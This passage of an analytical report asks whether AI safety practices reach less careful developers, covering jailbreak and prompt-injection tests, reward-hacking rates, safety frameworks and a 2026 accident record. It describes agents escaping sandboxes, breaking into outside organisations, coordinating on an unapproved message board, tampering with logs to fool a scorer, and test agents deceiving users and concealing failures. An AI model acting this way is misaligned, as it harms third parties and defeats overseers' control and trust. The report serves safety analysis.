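The 3.6% figure counts all releases equally. The nine companies have released 857 models, about 95 each, and many of those are probably small models or variants for which nobody would expect a separate safety report. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, some of which publish long reports on their major models but may not do so for minor ones. The percentage for important releases alone would be more informative and might be considerably higher.

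Companies may also test their models in private, or others may test the models without naming them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, does this regularly. In July 2025, it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, describes tests that found high safety risks, with most of the reported results anonymised. The companies and the government may therefore know about problems that the public can't trace to any model.

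Unpublished tests can make a company's own models safer, but they do less to spread safety practices to other developers, because competitors cannot learn from them, customers cannot compare the results, and outsiders cannot tell whether a company is falling below a norm. China's rules do not make up for this, because the binding ones, according to SemiAnalysis, mostly govern applications and their effects on users and do not require developers to assess or publish the risks that come with a model's capabilities.

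### How the models behave

Testing a model directly avoids relying on what its developer chooses to publish. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading closed models under identical conditions to measure how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one (get past its safeguards) and make it assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the jailbreak attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under 300 dollars.

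Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests for other kinds of failure in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 criteria. These include reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the task, and prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads, such as a web page. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%.

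| Company | Future of Life Institute score, summer 2026 | FAR.AI's attack, July 2026 | Reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5 held | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-5.6 Sol held | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 3.1 Pro broke for under $300 | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok 4.5 broke for under $300 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

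The test results match the ratings for three of these four companies, but not for Google DeepMind. Its paperwork puts it among the leaders in the ratings, but both of its models in the table did about as badly as xAI's. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had some of the lowest rates in Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, at 2.3% and 2.5%. Google evidently can protect a model against some attacks but doesn't protect all its models equally well. A company's average carefulness may therefore hide a weak model, just as an industry's average may hide a weak company.

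Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on OpenAI's board (PulseAugur, *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*). This is a reason for caution about a ranking that puts an OpenAI model first. The chipmaker Nvidia helped write twelve of the tracker's tests, but its own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did badly, following hidden instructions 94.3% of the time.

### Tests of open-weight models

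In December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a comparison of 15 open-weight models acting as agents, meaning they could use tools and carry out tasks as well as write text. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes the method. Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox without internet access, and other models judged whether it had helped.

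On average, the models complied with a dangerous request in about 15% of runs. The rate ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash, made by the Chinese company MiniMax.

The average applies to a user who picks a model at random. Someone who wants help with a crime would try the model least likely to refuse, and would try more than once. After five attempts, M3.1 Flash had complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If every attempt had an independent 44.2% chance of success, the figure would be about 95%, so the model seems to refuse some requests consistently. Those refusals provide some protection, but the safer responses of Inkling 2 Small add none, because anyone can download either model.

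Arena also found that models were far more likely to comply if they began by using a tool (26.9%) than if they first replied in words (2.1%). In 29.5% of cases, a model eventually refused but had already taken some action. Developers may be able to improve this easily, for instance by training models to consider a request before acting on it. Such a fix could spread even among developers with little interest in safety, since customers don't want agents that act without thinking.

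Being careful about one danger doesn't imply being careful about another. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the second safest model in Arena's comparison, complying with 8.4% of dangerous requests. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, where someone other than the user plants instructions for the model to follow, attackers succeeded against the same model 64.7% of the time. Any single score for a developer's carefulness therefore depends on how someone chooses to weight the different tests.

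The comparison between open and closed models also depends on how a tester treats safeguards outside the model. Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI models, launched a safety index in December 2026 that combines five evaluations. The index rewards models for refusing harmful requests, and also for answering harmless ones of the same type so that a model that refuses everything doesn't get the top score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company tests closed models through the developer's own service and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers.

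Testing an open-weight model without a classifier is the more realistic choice for misuse, because the index is meant to imitate a motivated attacker, and an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a filter against himself. Developers of open-weight models might object that a responsible business would run the model with a classifier, and testing the bare model does make open-weight models look worse than they are for accidents at an ordinary company that uses one.

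### How capable the least careful developers are

In the earlier worked example, improving mid-tier developers helped a great deal if the least careful developers had weak models, and very little otherwise. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That gap is within the limit Brundage and colleagues set for frontier systems, so the best open-weight models qualify.

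A year is short compared with the time it takes to build defences. According to the Future of Life Institute, in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, sometimes for under 50 dollars a run. If downloadable models still trail the best ones by about a year, in hacking as well as in general ability, anyone will be able to download a model like Mythos by about the middle of 2027. Anthropic's precautions with Mythos will then have given people some extra months to repair their software, which is valuable but will do little for anyone who doesn't make the repairs.

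An average lag can also be misleading, because some low-rated companies are closer to the front than others. DeepSeek did not have one of the ten most capable models in April 2026, when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index, but the institute kept it in because of its continued investment in advanced AI. By contrast, the two closed models whose safeguards were broken for under 300 dollars in FAR.AI's test were among the leading models of their time, so their developers were not behind.

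In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), an interview about a study he co-wrote on how a major AI-enabled terrorist attack might come about, computer scientist Stephen Casper says he expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, which is far below what this report calls a catastrophe.

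Casper also thinks that protecting a closed model is not especially hard. A developer that controls all access can combine training, filters and user monitoring, which he says makes a model very secure, though not perfectly so, against consistent misuse. FAR.AI drew a similar conclusion from its test and proposed a minimum standard for safeguards made up entirely of defences that some developers already use.

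So developers at the lower end have different prospects. A company with a poorly protected closed model could improve a great deal by copying its competitors, if it were willing. Most of the same defences would not help even a willing developer of open-weight models, because filters and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model. That developer would have to hold back its most dangerous models or find methods that still work after someone downloads the weights, and the leaders' current methods do not provide these.

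The comparison is different for accidents and loss of control. The companies with the best ratings also build many of the most capable systems, and none of them got better than a D+ for existential safety. If only the strongest models can escape human control, most of that risk may currently lie with the companies that look most careful, as in the last column of the worked example. Better practice at those companies would then reduce the risk more than a change at Mistral or DeepSeek, at least until those two catch up.

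### Developers and practices that ratings miss

The ratings cover a small and fairly prominent part of the field. The Future of Life Institute grades three of the nine Chinese companies in SemiAnalysis's count. It leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, although a MiniMax model had the worst result in Arena's test. The institute selects companies for their capability and adds at least one from each of three continents. This method is better suited to comparing leading developers than to finding the least careful one, especially if very careless developers are rare outliers.

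The ratings also don't cover modified copies of models. When someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and publishes the result, the copy circulates under a new name, with no company to grade. The Future of Life Institute does assess whether developers protect their safeguards against such changes, and Artificial Analysis removes the external filters before it tests. But an original model's measured refusal rate is only an upper limit on how safe its modified copies will be, and the most dangerous copies may come from someone who has never been subject to any safety framework.

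A company's rating depends on what it discloses. The institute cannot verify companies' claims and assumes that their official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much they spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It therefore can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. The grade is too low for a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing, and too high for one that publishes well-written policies but ignores them.

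Ratings may be as inaccurate for the best-rated companies as for the worst-rated. The institute's reviewers found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation, and the institute concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice. Four of the five best-rated companies had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development unilaterally. A safety framework's grade depends on what the document promises at the time, so weakening or dropping a pledge can lower a company's score without any change in its daily practice. Daily practice can also get worse for a long time before the score changes.

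## The accident record

In the summer of 2026, models from the best-rated companies broke into other organisations' computers, and outsiders learned a good deal about daily practice at those companies as a result. If the danger came from the least careful developers, the worst accidents should have happened at other companies.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access. The models escaped and, over several days, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to the company's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mostly looking for answers to the test problems they couldn't solve. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before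 the incident, and these made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

The agents held these discussions on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's software, although they were supposed to be working separately. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, estimates that about 1,200 agents used it. Most had already cheated to get the answer they needed. They carried on because their reasoning wrongly assumed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

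OpenAI accepts that its models were responsible and that its own precautions fell short. It monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the hacking tests. It had also left out the instructions and filters that protect the versions it sells. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the affected software rebuilt, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

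OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some large training runs.

OpenAI also invited outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period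 excluded the warnings that staff failed to pass on in May, so the public knows about those warnings mainly from OpenAI's own report.

### One testing firm and four developers

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

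In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, copied credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model compromised a third organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

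Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked that the connection was closed, and neither was monitoring the runs live. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and that its earlier security drive had missed tests, especially those run by other firms. It has since built a program that blocks escape attempts before they take effect. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the isolation before each test, state which targets are allowed, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the runs live.

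Greg Casar, a US congressman, asked Anthropic in an open letter whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026). Anthropic could not, because its first search had missed a fourth, from January 2026, which it found while collecting records for METR. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It then reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with altered evidence. The model still attacked when Anthropic made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness, and says its pre-release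 checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Irregular's mistake affected other customers too. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. Meta said it was investigating. In the radio report *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) described Meta's statement as brief and vague.

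Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. In one case it guessed a password, and in the other two it used credentials it found in public repositories, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google confirmed the breaches only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had informed the three companies and the authorities. It said it had not disclosed the breaches publicly because the model had stopped by itself and the safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

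OpenAI's models also had accidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI describes these and a separate case at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access to make its tests more realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the firm has fixed the faults and added safeguards, and that its audit continues. The Indian Express mentions another OpenAI case, a breach of a government health portal that Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent.

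One supplier's mistake therefore exposed four developers at once, a correlated failure of the kind that shared components make likely. But the repair also reached all four at once. Meta is well behind the leaders in the safety ratings, but it didn't have to choose better practice. Its tests became safer because a supplier it shares with the leaders had to improve. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers may have a similar effect if the testers apply them to every customer. Improvements like these can't reach a developer that never pays anyone to test its models.

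News of the accidents also spread usefully. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search within two days, and Irregular alerted the other developers within about a week of that.

### Why the accidents came from highly rated companies

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the top four places in the Future of Life Institute's index. Several explanations for the accident record are more plausible than careful companies being more dangerous than careless ones.

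The simplest explanation is that these companies run more tests. Nearly all of these accidents happened while someone was measuring whether a model could hack, which is itself a safety practice. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that did a thousand such runs in equally faulty conditions would have about a 4% chance of an accident. A developer that never tested its models for hacking ability would have no accidents of this kind, even though it would be less careful.

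Capability explains part of the record, particularly the Hugging Face case, where the agents combined several previously unknown security flaws. A weak model could not have done that. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and similar basic faults, so many less capable models might have done the same. Capability also doesn't determine whether a model misuses the access it gains. Anthropic rebuilt the main features of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in about 30%. Anthropic suspects that changes in training caused the difference, which would mean that a developer's care still matters among very capable models.

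Careful companies also look harder and disclose more. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed the intrusion. Casar argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and Anthropic says it began looking because of OpenAI's announcement. If the same breaches had happened at a developer that didn't look, quite possibly nobody would know about them. Google kept quiet for about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers. Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for specific models, so there is little reason to expect them to report accidents voluntarily.

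This bias probably shrinks as accidents get larger. Hugging Face noticed its intruders without OpenAI's help, and nobody could hide a catastrophe. The accidents missing from the record are mostly small ones, which could have served as warnings.

The remaining possibility is that the ratings measure written policies rather than practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both had good monitoring systems but did not apply them to the tests that went wrong, and this gap was hard to spot in published policies. The ratings were not entirely misleading, though, since both companies had poor grades for control of very advanced AI.

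Irregular may hold the evidence that could separate these explanations, since its tests for four developers had the same kind of fault. An outsider with access to all the transcripts could count the breaches per run and compare models of similar capability. If capability matters more than care, the breach rate should rise with capability and differ little between developers with equally capable models. If careful companies merely disclose more, a search of everyone's records should find a higher rate at the lower-rated developers. If the ratings measure written policies rather than practice, equally capable models should have different rates, but the ratings should not predict which are higher. Four developers are too few for a firm answer, and none of them is near the bottom of the ratings. For open-weight models, however, outsiders could run simulations like Anthropic's without permission.

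METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has already documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies. Until someone compiles a proper count, the number of tests and the willingness to disclose seem enough to explain why the known accidents cluster among top-rated developers, while capability explains why the one at OpenAI was so serious. The record counts against the strong sceptical view that careful developers contribute almost nothing to the total risk, since in the most serious of these accidents the second-best-rated company lost track of its own agents for more than a week. It doesn't show that lower-rated developers are safe.

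### Accidents at lower-rated developers

The best-documented accidents at a lower-rated developer involve xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to users on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions that bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish the instructions, add checks on who could change them and set up round-the-clock monitoring. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI blamed a software update that had been live for 16 hours. In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image editing after users made sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children.

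Known methods could probably have prevented all three incidents. Many software companies require a second person to approve a change before it goes live, and testing the new version on a sample of ordinary and provocative messages would probably have exposed the July behaviour. As for the images, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the science of preventing child abuse material and similar images as comparatively mature, but lacking standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. The July incident happened two months after xAI announced new precautions, so fixing the last accident evidently didn't prepare the company for the next one. This is an argument for adopting other developers' general methods instead of waiting to learn from one's own mistakes.

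Most of the record on Chinese developers comes from tests rather than accidents. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI agents had deceived users, evaded restrictions and concealed failures in tests. The tests don't measure how often the agents misbehave in ordinary use, but they suggest that the behaviour behind the American accidents is not limited to American models. Known methods may not prevent it, since Anthropic's newer models still misbehaved in about three out of ten simulations after considerable work on the problem.

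There is direct evidence that lower-rated developers have had accidents, some of which better practice would have prevented. But the Grok cases were far from catastrophic, and the more worrying accidents happened at companies that already had better practice.

### Whether existing methods would have been enough

Bengio and colleagues claim that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Their document came out of a May 2026 meeting and was published in July, so they probably did not have the hacking cases in mind. Those cases are therefore a reasonable test of the claim.

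When OpenAI reran the hacking tests with the instructions and software used in its public chatbot, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Checking whether the internet connection was closed would have prevented them with less effort.

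There are reasons to discount these results. The companies ran the experiments themselves, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so it did not test quite the same system it could have switched on in July. A hundredfold reduction may also leave considerable risk when a company runs thousands of agents. If 500 agents would otherwise have tried to break out, about five still would, and at OpenAI one agent's discovery quickly became available to the rest. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as a simulation too. The testers had also switched off the filters to measure what the models could do without them. Isolation, clear limits and live monitoring suit such tests because they can operate without hiding a model's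 abilities.

The claim holds less well for deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues themselves report that developers distribute models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities, and that users can consistently get around the safeguards. Many cases of misuse also involve open-weight models. Because of these gaps, the 2026 edition treats society's ability to withstand failures as a separate research area, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control.

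Accidents in 2026 happened mainly because developers didn't use safety methods they already knew. OpenAI, for example, had invented much of its own monitoring but hadn't switched it on in the right place. This limits what publishing methods can achieve, and is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' view that developers also need stronger incentives and accountability. But mid-tier developers may benefit more from published methods than the leaders did, because some of them have no such monitoring. They have a little time to adopt these methods, although OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. A company that reaches that level without live monitoring could have the same accident and not find out.

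### Small accidents as evidence about catastrophes

None of these accidents came near the scale of a catastrophe, and no AI system has caused one. This is only weak evidence of safety. The probability of four years without a catastrophe would be 66% if the chance of one were 10% a year, and 96% if it were 1% a year. After four such years, someone who began by thinking the two annual figures equally plausible should put the probability that the 1% figure is right at only 59%.

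Even this overstates how much we can learn from the record, because it treats the four years as alike. Models that can run a hacking campaign for days without human direction are very recent, so the relevant record covers only months. The record would also contain no catastrophe that killed everyone, however high the risk had been, because nobody would be left to read it if one had happened.

Small accidents can offer better evidence, but only if they have the same causes as the feared catastrophe, pass through some of the same steps, and end harmlessly because a later barrier held or people were lucky. Grok's posts about Hitler don't meet this standard, because there is no obvious path from them to mass deaths. The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions comes a little closer, because a company where one employee can alter a public system without review might also fail to stop an employee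 who wanted to do something much worse.

The Hugging Face incident is a better example of a precursor to losing control of AI. Agents left the environment their developer had put them in, cooperated through a channel it had not approved, and gained wide access to its systems and someone else's. Staff who had seen early signs didn't pass them on. Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer. But several ingredients of a catastrophe were missing. The agents were pursuing test answers rather than a lasting goal, some refused to take part, and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what was happening. The Anthropic incidents were further from a catastrophe, since each involved a single model that was working on its assigned task and didn't try to hide what it had done.

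Suppose, for illustration, that developers have five escapes a year like the one at OpenAI, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing into a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 0.5%. Better isolation that halves the number of escapes also halves the risk at any developer, careful or not, whose models are able to escape. But the accident record only provides the number of escapes. Nobody has observed the chance that an escape grows into a catastrophe, and that chance may rise as models improve. If it reached one in fifty, five escapes a year would mean a risk of nearly 10%, and halving their number would still leave a risk of about 5%, ten times the original.

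A fall in the number of accidents would also be hard to interpret. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating in their reasoning that the environment was simulated, so it's uncertain how they would behave in a real one. Developers might report fewer accidents because they stopped searching hundreds of millions of records for them.

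## How safety commitments spread among AI companies and then weakened

The four companies whose models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 had all published safety frameworks, and all had weakened or dropped a promise to stop developing systems that became too dangerous. Frameworks had spread from one company to a dozen in just over two years, and some companies began to weaken their commitments while others were still adopting them. This is the closest the AI industry has come to a norm cascade, so it offers some evidence on whether a norm can reach the least careful developers and last.

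### The three stages of a norm

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages by which a norm spreads among states. In the first, emergence, a few committed people persuade some governments to adopt the norm, usually out of conviction. Once enough governments have done so, others join in a cascade to look legitimate, fit in and be well thought of. In the last, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that people follow it without discussing it, and professions teach it to newcomers.

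Women's suffrage fits the pattern well. Twenty countries gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Countries began doing this without strong pressure from their own campaigners only after 1930.

Finnemore and Sikkink put the usual tipping point at about a third of all states, somewhat above the quarter of participants needed in Centola and colleagues' naming game. Support also matters more when it comes from critical states, those whose refusal would defeat the norm's purpose. In the campaign against land mines, the support of Britain and France, which produced them, therefore mattered more than that of a country with none. The norm cascaded even though the United States refused to sign the ban.

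The theory predicts that the first AI companies to adopt a safety norm will be led by people who believe in it, and that others will join later, even without such leaders, once refusing makes them stand out. Clear norms should do better than vague ones because everybody can see who is breaking them. Many norms should stall before any cascade starts. The comparison with states is weak in one respect, because a company that delays a product may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, while a country that gave women the vote lost nothing to a neighbour that refused.

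### Who adopted a framework, and why

Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and companies made further commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) classifies such commitments as self-regulation, along with the industry bodies where developers coordinate. Finnemore and Sikkink would call the summits and industry bodies "platforms", which most new norms need.

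Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, hoping to start what it calls a "race to the top". By its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a framework from the South Korean company NAVER in 2024 and one from Amazon in 2025. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 also have one. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025. They reported that the number had more than doubled that year, which implies there were about five at the start of 2025.

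Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute last graded them. But a Chinese industry alliance issued its own safety commitments in 2024, so a separate norm may be forming in China.

The evidence on why later companies adopted safety frameworks is mostly about timing. The number of frameworks doubled after the Seoul summit, while California and the European Union were preparing laws that refer to them, and Meta's later improvement also came as legal deadlines approached. A company that publishes a framework because a law is coming is not joining a cascade in the ordinary sense. But legal pressure and a cascade are hard to separate because, as GovAI notes, the voluntary frameworks were a foundation for those laws. Anthropic's example may therefore have influenced some late adopters through legislators.

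Recruitment may also spread safety practices. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that when candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, and thezvi worries that candidates may praise the practice only to look like a good fit. If this works as Amodei describes, it influences companies that compete with Anthropic for the same people, but it would put little pressure on a developer in another country that recruits elsewhere.

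Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades have a framework, well over a third. Under the theory, the other four should have started to feel conspicuous for lacking one. Perhaps they have but are slow to act. But Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba release capable open-weight models, so they are critical to any norm against misuse. If a dozen companies adopt the norm without them, a malicious user still has plenty of models to choose from.

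The norm was also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the study behind SaferAI's scores, found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as important as pausing development, and often don't make clear who would decide. A company can adopt such a framework without promising much, which helps explain why frameworks spread quickly and companies could easily back out.

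### The end of the pause promise

Anthropic presented its original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many readers took this as an unconditional promise to pause if necessary. But the policy had exceptions from the beginning, which GovAI traces through the successive versions.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Starting point | What could change it |
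|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Safeguards that keep risk acceptable, or a pause | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | Another developer passing a danger threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Existing protections and a short list of further promises | A clear lead for Anthropic, or strong safeguards at all the competitors that matter, either of which would oblige it to do more |

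Holden Karnofsky led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers weren't keeping similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding [itself] to the mast". GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression, and that some people have lost trust in its promises as a result.

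Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had come out. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but ambiguous results weren't persuasive. Some of the safeguards it would have needed were also beyond any single company. A RAND study judged the highest level of protection against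 theft of model weights "currently not possible".

Another reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI thinks it is better to admit such constraints than to maintain a promise nobody will follow, and points out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical of the company but agrees that breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently.

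Other companies have said less about why they changed their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts". Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They add that without a record of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. GovAI feared that others would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse, but that can't explain the weakening that came before it.

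Competition may not be the whole explanation. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) proposes that standards erode because shortcuts come to seem normal when one release after another passes without visible harm. It cites accounts from people who left AI companies between 2024 and 2026, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. The paper doesn't test this idea, but one could do so by coding every revision of every safety framework as stronger or weaker and comparing the dates with competitive events and accidents. If competition is the cause, weaker versions should follow rivals' advances. Complacency should instead produce weaker versions after periods without visible harm, and a visible accident should reverse the trend. OpenAI and Anthropic did tighten their controls after the break-ins of July 2026, when competition had hardly eased. That fits complacency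 a little better, although a company would probably respond to an embarrassing accident whatever had weakened its standards.

### How competitor clauses let the least careful set the level

A clause that ties one company's safeguards to another's conduct can lower or raise them. Anthropic's 2024 policy started from a high level, which the company could lower if a single capable rival didn't match it. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), starts lower, and the second trigger in the table requires strong evidence that all competitors that have a "highly capable" model, or are about to, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. One careless rival can therefore prevent the higher commitment from taking effect. Between its fixed promises and its ambitious recommendations, what Anthropic has to do depends on the least careful frontier developer.

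If several companies have clauses that let them match their least careful rival, one careless developer can lower care at all of them. Suppose four developers rate 8, 6, 5 and 2 for care on a ten-point scale, and the first three have such clauses. All three could drop to 2 without any change at the fourth. In Polborn's race, competition drives careful players to the level of the most reckless one, and these clauses permit that drop in advance.

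Stelling and colleagues found that several companies also measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have released, and warned that this could lower standards collectively. For example, ten companies might each allow themselves to release a model if it raises the existing danger by no more than 1%, with each release adding to the existing danger for the next company. If every model raises the danger by the full 1%, all the companies follow their own rules, but the danger rises by about 10% after each has released one model. If they each release one model a month, it more than triples in a year.

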